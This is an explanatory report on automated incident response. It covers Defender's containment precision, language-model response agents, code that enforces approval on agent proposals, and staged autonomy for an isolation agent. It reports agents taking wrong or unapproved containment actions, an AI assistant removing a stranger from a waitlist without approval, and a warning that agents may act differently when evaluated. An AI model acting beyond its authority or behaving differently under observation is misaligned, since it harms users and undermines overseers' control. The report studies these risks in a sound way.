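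Precision doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses. A detector that acted only on the most obvious attacks could have 99% precision and still miss most attacks.

In the threshold model, if the chance that a detection is correct is 99%, software should act alone when

hW < 99 × D

Even with a perfect approver (h = 1), software should therefore act alone as long as a wrong action costs less than 99 times as much as the delay. Wrongly isolating the accounts laptop costs $500, far below the limit of almost $2 million. Wrongly isolating the database server costs $400,000, also below its limit of $19.8 million, so requiring approval would do more harm than good if Defender were right about that server 99% of the time.

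But 99% is an average, which can hide poor results on rare targets. Suppose 9,950 of the 10,000 containments involve workstations and 50 involve database servers. If 60 of the workstation containments and 40 of the server containments are wrong, Defender is right 99.4% of the time about workstations and 20% of the time about servers. The overall figure is still 99%, but 20% is below the 67% threshold for the database server, so a person should approve any containment of it.

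These numbers are invented, but servers may well be harder to judge, because administrators and intruders both use PsExec, a tool for running commands on other computers. A company whose database server triggers one containment in five years will never see enough cases to measure the precision itself.

Microsoft also evaluates for itself which containments were correct, using machine learning, correlation between products and expert review. If this evaluation relies on the same misleading signals as the original decision, Microsoft could count a mistake as a success.

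Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint Contained 120,000 & Saved 180,000 Devices From Cyberattack*, a report on results that Microsoft published in 2025, gives an earlier and higher confidence figure, above 99.99%. The report describes it as a threshold the software must reach before acting, so it could be a score the software assigns rather than a measured success rate. If it were precision, fewer than one containment in 10,000 would be wrong, compared with one in 100 for the later figure. Because the two figures may measure different things, they don't show that Defender became less accurate.

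Past precision is also a poor guide to what happens when an attacker tries to provoke false containments. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning in SANS Institute research that, under certain conditions, an attacker could use the new isolation feature to disable all user accounts.

### Published results

Defender disrupts about 68,000 attacks a month and stops ransomware in an average of 30 seconds, according to Microsoft's *defender news* in November 2026. The 2025 figures in Cyber Security News were 35,000 incidents a month and three minutes. The averages are hard to interpret without knowing when timing starts. QNET's 128 seconds ran from the first alert, whereas trackr.live cites a ransomware case in which Defender blocked the attackers about 30 minutes into the attack.

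Counts of devices saved are even harder to interpret because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. Microsoft reported in 2025 that it had saved more than 180,000 devices in six months, or about 30,000 a month. The November 2026 figure is 580,000 a month, roughly 19 times as many, although the number of disrupted attacks only doubled. Attacks may have become larger, or Microsoft may have changed how it counts.

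TechCentral.ie (2024), citing Microsoft's own data, reports that the share of ransomware attacks reaching the encryption stage fell threefold over two years. Microsoft says attack disruption contributed to the drop, but it's unclear how much came from other defenses.

In one case study, ransomware attackers hit a multinational organization in early 2024. Defender ran on its roughly 2,100 user devices, and a competitor's product ran on its 1,000 servers. According to Cyber Security News, Defender's attack disruption started within two minutes of detection and kept more than 2,000 devices from being encrypted. In a second wave, it protected over 99% of the devices, while the attackers compromised every server. This is strong evidence that Defender helped the user devices, but it is a poor comparison of the two products, because attackers often put more effort into servers and Defender did not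 have to protect any.

False containments by attack disruption almost certainly happen, but there seem to be no detailed public accounts of one. The mass account lockouts in April 2025 came from Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra ID, not attack disruption. If each of the 68,000 monthly disruptions involved one containment and 1% were wrong, there would be 680 false containments a month. Most would probably involve laptops that staff quickly released, which nobody would have much reason to publicize.

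trackr.live notes that Microsoft has not published false-positive rates for the wider deployment. A customer sees only the containments on its own network, while Microsoft can compare them across customers. It could publish, for servers and workstations separately, how many containments it later judged wrong and how long each lasted. It could also publish how many containments staff reversed within an hour, which would be a useful check on Microsoft's own grading, although staff sometimes release a device because they have finished cleaning it.

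### Restricting accounts before anyone misuses them

Even correct containments may not stop an intruder who has many stolen accounts. Microsoft describes an intruder who broke into a public sector organization in June 2025 and within about a day had copied the domain's store of account credentials. Defender blocked an administrator's account after the intruder used it, and the intruder switched to other accounts. Weeks later the intruder returned and Defender blocked more accounts. The intruder then tried passwords across the network and gained access to at least 14 servers.

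Partway through the campaign, Microsoft activated predictive shielding, which restricts accounts whose credentials an attacker has probably stolen, even if nobody has misused them yet. Defender contained at least one of the most powerful administrator accounts this way. The attack ended on July 28. Microsoft credits the new feature with changing the outcome. That is plausible, but the intruder may have had other reasons to stop.

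Precision is hard to measure for this kind of action because reviewers may never find out which containments were right. Restricting the account was a mistake if the attacker never had the password, but if the attacker did have it, the restriction may prevent the misuse that would have proved the theft.

A newer feature, vulnerability shielding, reached preview in November 2026. It temporarily restricts network access and permissions on systems with an unpatched flaw. Before an attack, Defender tests each proposed restriction against 90 days of the customer's past activity and applies it only after a person approves. During an attack, it applies restrictions without approval. This fits the threshold model, because waiting usually does little harm until someone is attacking.

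### Excluding a system

Customers can exclude accounts, addresses and groups of devices from attack disruption. Microsoft advises against this because exclusions weaken protection against serious attacks. An exclusion stops Defender from mistakenly containing a system the business needs, but it also leaves an attacker a system to work from. TechCentral.ie reports that attackers continue to use unmanaged devices to get in or to encrypt other machines remotely. Defender still monitors an excluded server, unlike an unmanaged device, but an attacker there would have more time to act.

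According to Microsoft's configuration guide, attack disruption acts without approval even on device groups set to "semi" automation. A manager could easily choose "semi" for a server expecting to approve those actions, because Microsoft describes one "semi" level as requiring approval for all remediation actions. Only "no automated response" excludes a group from attack disruption, and it also turns off automated investigation.

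Microsoft's advice makes sense for most computers. If Defender's precision on ordinary laptops is near 99%, excluding them would expose a company to large losses to avoid small ones. An exclusion is easier to justify when a wrong containment could be disastrous, or when nobody knows how accurate Defender is for that kind of system. trackr.live mentions tablets in surgical suites and workstations on trading floors, and recommends that business leaders, not the SOC alone, decide what belongs on the exclusion list.

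A company can also let an isolated workstation keep using certain programs or reaching certain destinations. For example, a surgical tablet might stay connected to patient records while Defender blocks everything else. Automatic isolation follows the same exceptions as manual isolation, so a long list that administrators wrote for manual isolation could let malware keep communicating after an automatic one.

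A person has to make the containment decision for any excluded system, so a company that excludes its database server also needs someone who can respond quickly at night.

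## Language-model agents compared with fixed playbooks

Microsoft designs and tests Defender's built-in detectors, and customers have little control over how they work. A company that wants automation suited to its own accounts and servers can write a SOAR playbook or let a language-model agent choose the steps. An invented incident shows how the two differ.

### A stolen payroll account

On the evening before payday, an attacker steals the password to a company's "payroll" account and uses the account to send 400 employees a link to a fake sign-in page. The company's payroll service uses the same account to email payslips and, at midnight, to send the salary file to the bank. The security alert about the attack is correct, but the wrong response could stop everyone's pay.

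| Step | Playbook | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read the alert | Copies the sender and the link from the alert | Reads the alert and one of the messages |
| Check that the attack is real | Finds the link in a list of known phishing sites | Does the same, then finds an unusual foreign sign-in in the logs |
| Find out who uses the account | Has no step for this | May find a directory note saying that salary payments depend on the account |
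| Stop the attacker | Disables the account and revokes its sessions | May propose revoking the sessions and allowing sign-ins only from the payroll server |
| Remove the mail | Purges everything the account sent that day, including the payslips | May quarantine only the messages that contain the link |
| Finish | Opens a ticket | Writes a summary for an analyst |

The playbook stops the phishing quickly, but the salary file never reaches the bank. It would treat any other service account the same way. Once someone notices, an engineer can add a condition that refers cases involving any account on a list of service accounts to a person, and the playbook will apply it every time.

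The engineer could also have found the error beforehand. A playbook with three yes-or-no checks has at most eight paths, so it is practical to run a dummy account through all of them. But this only works if someone thinks to test a service account and the list stays up to date.

The agent might avoid a mistake that nobody foresaw, but it might also skip the directory, or find no note there, and disable the account just as the playbook did. It can also make different choices in different runs on the same alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a test of language models on incident analysis, found that scores varied little between runs, but the models did not consistently use the same commands for similar questions.

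An agent's overall score can vary little between runs even when its individual decisions vary a lot. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) cites a language-model scanner for AI agent add-ons whose verdict changed for 14% of the add-ons across five runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. A company therefore can't infer from an agent's average score what the agent will do to a specific account, such as payroll.

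Finding a rare mistake takes many tests. Suppose the agent disables the payroll account in one run out of 50. The chance that this doesn't happen in any of 20 test runs is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The company would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, and those runs would cover only this incident.

Practitioners disagree about how much such a mistake matters. Thurner and colleagues interviewed one who thought that accidentally locking an account was "not a big deal" because an administrator could unlock it the next day, and another who considered automated actions too risky. The first practitioner is right about most employees' accounts, but a next-day unlock would be too late for this one, at least on the evening before payday.

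Some systems combine the two approaches. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes a SOAR system in which a language model reads a plain-language playbook and chooses each branch based on earlier results. The system keeps the expert's outline, but a tester can no longer be sure which branch it will take.

### Experiments with response agents

Kim Hammar and co-authors have developed a series of agents that plan a whole recovery. For *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025), they trained a fairly small model on 68,000 examples. At each step, the model generates three possible actions, simulates the rest of the recovery three times for each, and picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery.

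Six yes-or-no values record whether the defender has contained the attack, assessed it, preserved evidence, removed the attacker, fixed the weakness and restored service. Recovery time is the number of actions, not minutes, until all six are "yes". An action that includes unnecessary steps counts as two.

The score doesn't measure disruption either. Disabling the payroll account would count as progress because it would change "contained" from no to yes. The system would not be fully recovered until the account worked again, but the score would not count the missed salary payments.

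*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) added a way for the agent to revise its plan when new alerts differ from the ones it predicted. Planning five actions took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, longer than the 15-minute approval delay in the earlier examples, so removing the approval gate would not make this agent fast. The agent also predicted alerts from normal activity less accurately than alerts from common attacks, which is a serious weakness for a SOC where most alerts are false.

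In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026), the agent first tries its commands on a digital twin, a working copy of the affected network, and rejects those that fail. The reported execution times exclude the time spent on planning and these trials. A trial on the twin could reveal that disabling an account stops salary payments, but only if the twin includes the payroll service and someone has written a test of whether salaries still go out.

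In *STAIR*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured disruption. They attacked running systems and gave their agent 33 response tools. The agent keeps a map of the affected machines, the attack and its own actions, and consults a database of how earlier actions turned out. One entry is a warning that shutting down a web service stopped an attack but also made the service unavailable.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) is the experiment closest to the payroll incident. In it, an attacker uses phishing to steal credentials, moves to other systems and tries to take data. The agent reads simulated logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate computers, block domains and reset users. Barnes ran four general-purpose models through 40 episodes each.

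| Study | Environment | Comparison | Recovery | Wrong or needless actions | Disruption to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammar and colleagues (2025) | Logs of 25 past incidents | Three larger general models | 13.5 steps, against 16.2 for the best general model | 8.4, against 11.1 (labeled as percentages) | Not measured |
| Gao and colleagues (February 2026) | Logs from four published collections | Three general models | Up to 23% shorter, in steps | Each adds a penalty to recovery time | Not measured |
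| Gao and colleagues (August 2026) | Copy of a five-server network, three attacks | Four general models and two research systems | About 90% of runs recovered, against under 75% for general models; execution 15.1% faster | 14.7% of 150 sampled actions made too little progress | Not measured |
| Jiang and colleagues | 14 test cases on running systems | The coding agent Claude Code with three models, and two research systems | 91% of recovery checks met, against 78% for the strongest rival; 18.6 steps, against 19.2 | 66% of actions made no verified progress, against 86% | 100% of service requirements met, against 94% |
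| Barnes | Simulated phishing and stolen credentials | Four general models with one another | Not measured | At least one wrong containment in 45% to 82.5% of episodes | Only indirectly, through wrong containments |

Hammar and colleagues' figures for needless actions may be mislabeled counts, because in every row of their results the figure is about five lower than the recovery time. If so, more than half of the average recovery time was spent on steps that didn't help. They recommend that in most cases people validate the model's actions before execution.

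Jiang and colleagues found no verified progress from 66% of actions, but many of those actions may still have been useful, because investigating an attack may not change anything that the researchers' checks measure.

Their results suggest that the agent relies heavily on records of past mistakes. Without the database, it met only 70% of the service requirements, and its rate of collateral damage rose from zero to 30%. Twelve of the 14 test cases were new examples of attack types already in the database, so the full agent's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar attacks. A company would also need records from its own systems to learn what depends on its payroll account.

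An agent can avoid disruption by doing very little. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, one research system met every service requirement but passed only 4% of the recovery checks. The method from Hammar and colleagues met 83% of the service requirements and passed 48% of the recovery checks, although Jiang and colleagues had to use another model to turn its written plans into commands.

In a second test, the agent from Jiang and colleagues defended a simulated network where attacks continued while simulated employees worked. It reduced the total penalty by 36.6% compared with no defense. Claude Code, using the same underlying model, reduced it by 10.8%, and random actions reduced it by 0.3%. The agent's choices clearly mattered, but the penalty is a single score that doesn't show how much disruption the agent caused.

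The models Barnes tested always identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against harmless targets too. Only 38% to 54% of their containment actions followed a check of trusted evidence about the target, so it is doubtful that they would have looked up the payroll account.

The language models took roughly three wrong containment actions for every seven right ones. Under the threshold model, an agent whose proposals are right 70% of the time could isolate the accounts laptop without approval (threshold 2.4%) and, just barely, the database server (67%). But every episode contained a real attack, and most SOC alerts don't involve one, so the share of right actions would probably be lower in practice. On the other hand, the prompt listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The models also date from late 2025, and newer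 ones may be more careful.

None of these experiments ran a conventional playbook on the same incidents. Hammar and colleagues argue plausibly that their plans are more specific than playbooks and don't need experts to configure them, but they measured their gains against other AI systems.

### Letting the model propose and ordinary code decide

A company can use an agent's judgment without letting the agent make the final decision. The model chooses an action from a fixed list and fills in typed parameters, which accept only certain kinds of value. To disable an account, it might have to supply an account identifier from the company directory, an alert number and a duration of no more than four hours. Ordinary code outside the model then allows the action, refuses it or sends it to a person. This follows the Five Eyes advice that agents should not decide which of their actions need approval.

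*G8TED Framework* (Kapoor, 2025) describes a design of this kind, and Kapoor is also building a product to enforce it. The policy can allow an action, deny it, require approval, or record it without carrying it out, as in shadow mode. By default, it requires approval for actions that affect many systems or mailboxes, critical assets, or privileged accounts.

In the payroll incident, the model might propose disabling the account. The code would find the account on the list of service accounts and send the proposal to an analyst, whether or not the model had read the directory note. It would also send the purge to an analyst because it involved so many messages. The code could immediately allow a proposal to disable an ordinary employee's account.

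Putting the same rules in the model's prompt is much less reliable, as *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) showed. The study gave two models 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC and a list of five actions: collecting evidence, isolating a computer, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outgoing address and restoring a computer. Isolation and restoration required approval. Each model planned a response to every incident twice, once with the rules in its prompt and once without.

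When the rules were in the prompt, the share of plans that broke them fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Code outside the models then removed all 466 unapproved actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations) and none of the steps that human analysts had taken in the same incidents.

The analysts' plans broke no rules, but comparing them with the models' plans isn't fair because the researchers assumed the analysts had approval for their isolations. Nobody carried out the models' plans, so the experiment didn't measure recovery time or disruption to users.

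The design prevents the model from inventing a command or skipping an approval gate, as long as the agent has no credentials that bypass the code, but it doesn't ensure that a permitted action is sensible. In 90 plans, the models proposed blocking an outgoing address when the analysts had not. The code allowed these proposals because no rule covered blocking.

Code that checks an agent's proposals can also let through a permitted action aimed at the wrong target. Suppose an employee reports a phishing message, and the agent confuses the employee's account with the one that sent it. If the code allows the agent to disable employees' accounts, a proposal to disable the reporter's account is valid in every field. Requiring the target to appear in the alert would not help, because the alert names both accounts. Text in logs or mail can also mislead an agent into proposing a permitted but harmful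 action.

Blocking bad actions does not fix a plan that omits a necessary one. In 515 plans, the models in the experiment by Barbieri and colleagues left out administrator password resets that the analysts had made. The researchers' code can insert a required action, but only if someone has written a rule that requires it.

An action's parameters need as much control as the list of permitted actions, as a small case outside security shows. In August 2026, ASD (2026) relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the booking system allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not reverse. A fixed list that included "remove from waiting list" would not have prevented the removal if the action accepted any customer's number. The code would also have to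 check that the booking belonged to the assistant's user.

The equivalent check for response actions depends on accurate records of what each account and computer does. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a system that ranks containment options partly by how much downtime the business can tolerate. If the company has recorded the payroll account as an ordinary mailbox, both the ranking and the approval rule will use the wrong information. The code will make the same mistake every time, as a playbook would.

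The agent may still notice from sent mail that the account handles salaries. The code should therefore let the agent ask for approval of an action that the rules would allow, but never let it waive approval that the rules require. When a model is uncertain, Kapoor's default is to record the action without carrying it out. For a stolen account, paging someone at once would be better, because the attacker can still use the account while the proposal sits in a log.

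## Widening an isolation agent's authority step by step

Ordinary code can restrict an agent to a written set of permitted actions, but someone has to decide when an action no longer needs approval. The endpoint-isolation row in *The Security Autonomy Matrix* shows how a company might relax approval in stages. In Zeltser's hypothetical example, an analyst approves every isolation at first, and three months of accurate isolations would justify letting the agent isolate a few workstations on its own.

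Zeltser compares the agent to a medical resident, who performs procedures under supervision before performing them alone. The Five Eyes guidance, written by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, also recommends raising autonomy gradually and reducing it after failures, but it gives no numbers.

### From shadow mode to acting alone

Zeltser's row has no shadow mode. Its nearest level is L1, where the agent recommends and people act, but a recommendation can sway the analyst who reads it. In shadow mode, analysts can decide without seeing the agent's proposals, so the team can compare two independent judgments. The table adds a shadow stage before Zeltser's two stages. Asterisks mark Zeltser's conditions, and the other conditions are illustrative.

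| Stage | Entry test | Limits | Demotion trigger | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent can read the logs it needs | It records proposals and has no permission to isolate | Repeated proposals to isolate clean machines restart the trial | After three months, the SOC manager promotes the agent, extends the trial or ends it |
| Approval of each isolation | 60 correct proposals in a row, and successful isolation and release of test laptops | An analyst approves each isolation; the incident-response lead approves any server or more than five workstations* | Two false isolations in a quarter keep the agent here*; more send it back to shadow mode | Yearly review; the agent stays at this level if nobody renews the row* |
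| Acting alone | A quarter of accurate isolations*, with enough cases to support the error rate the company will accept | High-confidence detections and at most five workstations per incident* | Two false isolations in a quarter* | Yearly review; the agent returns to approval if nobody renews the row* |

At the approval stage, the team should count every proposal, including the ones analysts refused. Suppose the agent proposes 80 isolations in a quarter, analysts refuse 20 because the laptops are clean, and the other 60 turn out to be right. A quarter of the agent's proposals were wrong, but if the team counted only the isolations that took place, the agent would have a perfect record and seem to qualify for promotion. The team also has to examine the isolated laptops afterward, because an analyst's approval does not prove that an attacker was there.

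Keeping the agent at the approval stage also carries risk. Darktrace, which sells automated response, describes a customer that had set the product to wait for human confirmation. Malware called XorDDoS arrived in the early hours, when probably nobody was around to confirm the response, and the attack succeeded. Darktrace claims that automatic action would have entirely prevented the infection. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but a long approval delay at that hour is easy to believe. A company could first let its agent act without approval on nights and weekends, when waiting does the most damage.

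Promotion and demotion need different procedures. In Zeltser's framework, only the person accountable for the workflow may grant more autonomy, however good the agent's record. Demotion can be automatic, and the Five Eyes guidance recommends this kind of restriction on an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If a person has to demote the agent, Zeltser suggests measuring how long the change takes, because the agent keeps its old authority until someone reconfigures the tool.

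Expiry catches problems that the triggers miss. When a row expires, Zeltser returns everything above L2 to L2, including the agent's reads, so an analyst has to approve each log query. This inconvenience is meant to push the accountable person to review the agent's record. But a forgotten renewal could stop the agent from investigating during an attack. Removing only the authority to isolate would keep most of the pressure to renew and do less harm.

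Many SOCs do not yet have a record to review. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. When analysts consult an AI tool informally, nobody logs which of its suggestions were right.

### How many correct isolations are enough

A clean quarter may mean six isolations at one company and 600 at another, so a promotion test should count cases, not months. Suppose each isolation has the same chance p of being false, independent of the others. The chance of n correct isolations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

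(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 correct isolations and no false ones, the error rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 such isolations. After only six, the exact bound is 39%.

An agent that isolates 20 computers a month reaches 60 in a quarter but needs 15 months to reach 300, so under a yearly review the row would expire before the agent reached 300.

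Requiring sixty clean cases screens out bad agents better than it identifies excellent ones. An agent with a 5% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing, and one with a 2% error rate has a 30% chance. An agent with a 1% error rate has only a 55% chance, so the test would hold back a very good agent almost half the time.

The test gets much weaker if the team restarts the count after every mistake. An agent with a 5% error rate will produce 60 correct isolations in a row after about 414 attempts on average, or 21 months at this company. The team should therefore keep the whole record. With one false isolation, the company needs about 475 cases in total, not 300, to lower the bound to 1%.

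Cases from the same attack are not independent. If 60 isolations come from 12 phishing campaigns, and the agent is either right or wrong about a whole campaign, the company has 12 independent cases, not 60, and an upper bound of 22%. The cases should also match the authority being considered. Correct isolations of servers, or of laptops after weak alerts, are weak evidence of how the agent handles high-confidence detections on workstations.

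Under the threshold model, surprisingly little evidence is enough to justify letting the agent act alone. For the accounts laptop, acting alone is worthwhile if the agent is right more than 2.4% of the time, and five correct isolations in a row already support a rate of at least 55%. For the database server, the threshold is 67%, and eight correct isolations in a row would be enough.

However, the threshold only marks when acting is better than waiting on average, and a company also has to deal with the mistakes. At 60 isolations a quarter, an agent with a 5% error rate makes three false isolations on average and has an 81% chance of making at least two, enough to trigger its demotion. At a 1% error rate, that chance is 12%. Sixty clean cases are reasonable grounds for a trial with five workstations, but 300 would be a better basis for raising the limit.

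Even eight cases are hard to collect for servers. A company that isolates one database server a year would need eight years, and by then it would probably have replaced both the server and the agent. It should keep requiring approval to isolate servers, even if the agent seems excellent elsewhere, because it can't test the agent on them.

Like the clean quarter, Zeltser's demotion trigger ignores how many isolations the agent has performed. Two mistakes in six isolations are alarming, while two in 600 are a very good result. A busy SOC could demote the agent when its rate of routine mistakes gets too high, or after a single false isolation that causes serious harm.

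### What shadow mode cannot show

*Why Autonomous Enforcement Must Earn Authority* calls shadow mode a prerequisite for letting software act, and recommends that people review a varied sample of its recorded decisions against explicit thresholds. This is a good way to find out whether the agent picks the right computers to isolate, but it doesn't show what happens when those computers go offline.

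Suppose the agent's log contains a proposal to isolate a finance department workstation at 3 a.m. An analyst agrees that the workstation had malware and marks the proposal correct. The analyst doesn't know that the workstation sends payments to suppliers at 6 a.m., and the agent has no data on this either. Because nobody isolated the workstation, the payments went out as usual, and the log doesn't show that isolation would have stopped them.

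The command itself may also fail. Lindahl-Wise, in *When Attacks Move in Seconds*, warns that response actions that worked last quarter may break today because someone has changed a configuration. Shadow mode can't reveal such failures because it never sends the command, so the team should regularly isolate and release a few test laptops, including one on a VPN.

A shadow log is least informative about how an attacker would react to an isolation. If the agent had isolated the first laptop at minute 6, that might have stopped the attack and made its proposed isolations of the next four laptops unnecessary. The log may therefore overstate how many isolations the agent needs. It could also understate the number, because an attacker who loses one laptop may immediately start encrypting files on the others or switch to another stolen account, as the intruder at the public sector organization did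 when Defender blocked the first account.

Shadow mode doesn't show how users react to isolation. An employee whose laptop goes offline before a deadline may finish the work on a personal computer that the SOC can't monitor. Shadow mode also puts no load on the help desk, so the company doesn't learn whether staff can release five laptops at the speed assumed in the matrix row.

The Five Eyes guidance warns that language-model agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so an agent that can tell its commands have no effect may act differently once they do. It is difficult to hide from the agent that its commands have no effect. If the tool falsely reports that it has isolated a laptop, the agent will soon find new network traffic from that laptop in the logs.

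Having an analyst approve each isolation fills many of these gaps because the isolations are real, but the analyst still limits the harm. At this stage, the company should record how long each release took, which business processes stopped and what the attacker did next.

### Why a new model reopens the grant

Zeltser reopens the decision after any significant change to the agent's model or version, because the agent earned its authority under the old one. Statistically, 300 clean cases bound only the old model's error rate. The new model may make fewer mistakes overall but still make different ones, perhaps on the payroll department's laptops.

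Instructions that worked for one model may not work for its replacement. In the SOCpilot experiment by Barbieri and colleagues, putting the same rules in the prompt slightly reduced one model's violations and more than doubled another's.

Starting over after every model update would be impractical. A company that needs 15 months to collect 300 cases might change models several times before it finished, and staying on an old model to keep its record would mean giving up better detection. As a compromise, the company could run the new model on saved evidence from past cases, which may take hours instead of months, and compare its proposals with what the team later found. The agent could then spend a few weeks at the approval stage before regaining its authority.

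Saved cases are an imperfect test. The new model may request logs that nobody kept, and the results will look too good if engineers tuned the agent's prompt on those cases. The company should keep some cases that nobody has used for tuning. It should also ask its vendor for notice of model changes, since the vendor can switch a hosted product's model without the customer doing anything. New prompts, tools and detection rules can also change the agent's behavior, so the company should reconsider the agent's authority after a large change to any of them.

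### Pre-approved actions and standard changes

Once the agent may act alone, its authority resembles an entry in Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix. As Zeltser describes it, the matrix lists actions that are "small and reversible by design", which software may take at machine speed. Each has a named approver and a documented way to undo it. Software can take qualifying actions without further approval, but a person must approve any others.

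Fuller's yes-or-no list is easier to enforce than five autonomy levels, and an analyst can check it quickly during an incident. Zeltser's matrix also covers the stages before an action qualifies, when a company collects its evidence. A company could use the matrix to record how the agent gained its authority and the list to record what it may currently do.

IT departments have long handled routine work in a similar way. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, distinguishes normal changes from standard changes. Someone assesses and authorizes each normal change individually. For a standard change, such as replacing a laptop, the organization assesses the procedure once and authorizes it in advance. Staff can then make the change without new approval if they follow the procedure and record each use. Emergency changes go through a faster approval process.

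Isolating a workstation could become a standard change. A written procedure would state which detections and computers qualify, how many the agent may isolate, and who can release them. The agent's software would open a change record for each isolation, so an IT engineer investigating a dead network connection would find the cause within seconds.

Staff can schedule a laptop replacement for a quiet afternoon, but an attacker's behavior determines when an isolation happens and which computer it affects. The authorization therefore has to cover the worst permitted case, such as isolating five workstations in one small team on payday.

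### Security, IT operations and the owner of the machine

Companies generally blame the security team for breaches and IT operations for downtime. The computer that the agent isolates usually belongs to a third group, such as an accounts department that depends on a laptop or a sales department that depends on an order server. So each group has a different reason to want the agent to act or wait.

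Blame within the security team can have the opposite effect. *Autonomic Security* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, argues that analysts learn to wait because one who causes a brief outage faces a formal review and an angry executive, whereas one who fails to contain an attack has made "a reasonable judgment call under uncertainty". In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Paul Nguyen, co-chief executive of the security startup Permiso, says responders worry about losing their jobs if they cut off the chief executive's email.

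The blog post's remedy is to review inaction as seriously as action. It also argues that a false block is less burdensome than a false alert, because restoring a connection takes less effort than investigating harmless traffic. That may be true for the SOC, which investigates the alerts. But the user and the help desk bear most of the burden of a false block, so a security team that counts only its own time will isolate too readily.

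Surveys suggest divided authority is common. In Futurum's *Endpoint Security Impacted by Ownership and Productivity* (2025), 50.5% of organizations said IT operations owns endpoint security with oversight from the security team, 32.1% said the two share it, and only 15.6% said the security team owns it entirely. Crowley found that 24% of SOCs had fully integrated their dashboards and workflows with IT operations. When an agent isolates an endpoint, the reason may therefore be obvious to the SOC, but the people who have to fix the endpoint may see only an unexplained fault.

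Uncertainty about who is in charge also delays responses. ASIS International's *CISOs* describes a survey for the incident-response company Cytactic in which about 70% of senior US security leaders said internal conflict during a crisis caused more trouble than the attack. About 41% had delayed a response because they were unsure who had final authority. Although 90% felt sure their teams knew who was in charge, 54% said the decision-maker often changed during an incident. Many of these conflicts involved executives, lawyers and communications staff, so the figures don't show how often security and IT operations disagree about isolating a computer.

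Slow isolation is also common. In a survey reported by SecurityBrief, 17% of 700 IT and security decision-makers said their organizations could isolate a compromised system in near real time, and 51% said it took hours, days or weeks. Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches, commissioned the survey. The delays could come from missing tools or staff as easily as from disputes over authority.

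In NIST's guidance, Nelson and colleagues leave it to each organization's policy to name the roles that may disconnect equipment, rather than giving the decision to one department. They recommend giving those roles all the authority they need. System owners can advise on priorities and should hear how the response is going, but the guidance doesn't give them a veto. It also says that decisions during an incident should take account of operational and safety risks as well as cybersecurity.

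### Three ways to divide the decision

Suppose a high-confidence detection fires at 3 a.m. on the finance workstation that sends supplier payments at 6 a.m.

If security decides alone, the agent isolates the workstation immediately. This stops the attacker from reaching other computers through it, but the payments may fail before anyone in finance wakes up. This arrangement works well for an ordinary laptop, because the SOC knows enough about the likely harm from isolating it, but badly for a machine whose importance only its owner understands.

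If the system owner decides, the SOC has to wake the finance manager. The manager knows about the payments but may be unable to judge the evidence of an attack, and has a strong reason to hope the alert is false. Finding the owner can also take too long. At the government body that CISA's red team broke into, defenders closed an alert about a server after failing to work out who owned it.

Under the third arrangement, security, IT operations and finance agree on limits beforehand. The agent may isolate the workstation at once but must page an on-call engineer, who has three hours to send the payments from another computer or release the isolated workstation. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering how long a containment measure will last, so the agreement could require the owner's consent to keep the workstation isolated past noon. This protects both the network and the payments if someone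 identified the payment job in advance.

*Autonomic Security* proposes that the SOC set a deadline for owners to register critical systems and any special containment requirements. After that, the SOC may act on everything else under the default policy. This is quicker than waiting for a perfect inventory, and it gives the work to the people who know the systems. But the post goes too far in saying that a payroll failure would not be a security failure if finance had never registered the account, since employees would still go unpaid. A safer default is to let the agent isolate unregistered workstations but ask before isolating unregistered servers.

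Lindahl-Wise, who works for a company that runs outsourced SOCs, also recommends a "Do Not Touch" tier for some critical systems. Someone has to be available at any hour to decide whether to isolate them, as with systems excluded from Defender's automatic containment. Lindahl-Wise suggests rehearsing automated responses in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an imagined incident. An exercise with the finance manager and the on-call engineer could uncover the 6 a.m. payments before a real isolation disrupted them.

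The on-call engineer's power to reverse an isolation should also have limits. An engineer judged on uptime may release a compromised computer too soon, so they should have the agent's evidence and a direct line to the SOC. The agreement should also state who decides if the engineer and the SOC disagree. It makes sense to keep a laptop isolated until both agree to release it, because waiting usually does little harm.

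When the agent isolates a computer by mistake, staff must still be able to release it quickly. *Autonomic Security* advises against automating any containment that staff can't reverse within 60 seconds, and warns that a SOC that answers threats in minutes may take days to answer an IT ticket. Sixty seconds is too strict for isolation, since some computers take longer to check in and receive the release command. But release requests should go to the on-call engineer rather than the ordinary ticket queue. The engineer should call the user back on a known number before releasing the computer, because criminals who can impersonate IT staff over the phone can also impersonate an employee who wants a laptop reconnected.

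## Outages caused by security software and security responses

Staff can quickly release a wrongly isolated computer only if the tool for releasing it still works. In several well-known outages, the mistake also disabled the usual way of reversing it. Not all of these outages came from automatic responses. One came from a routine update to security software, and another came from a response that a person ordered.

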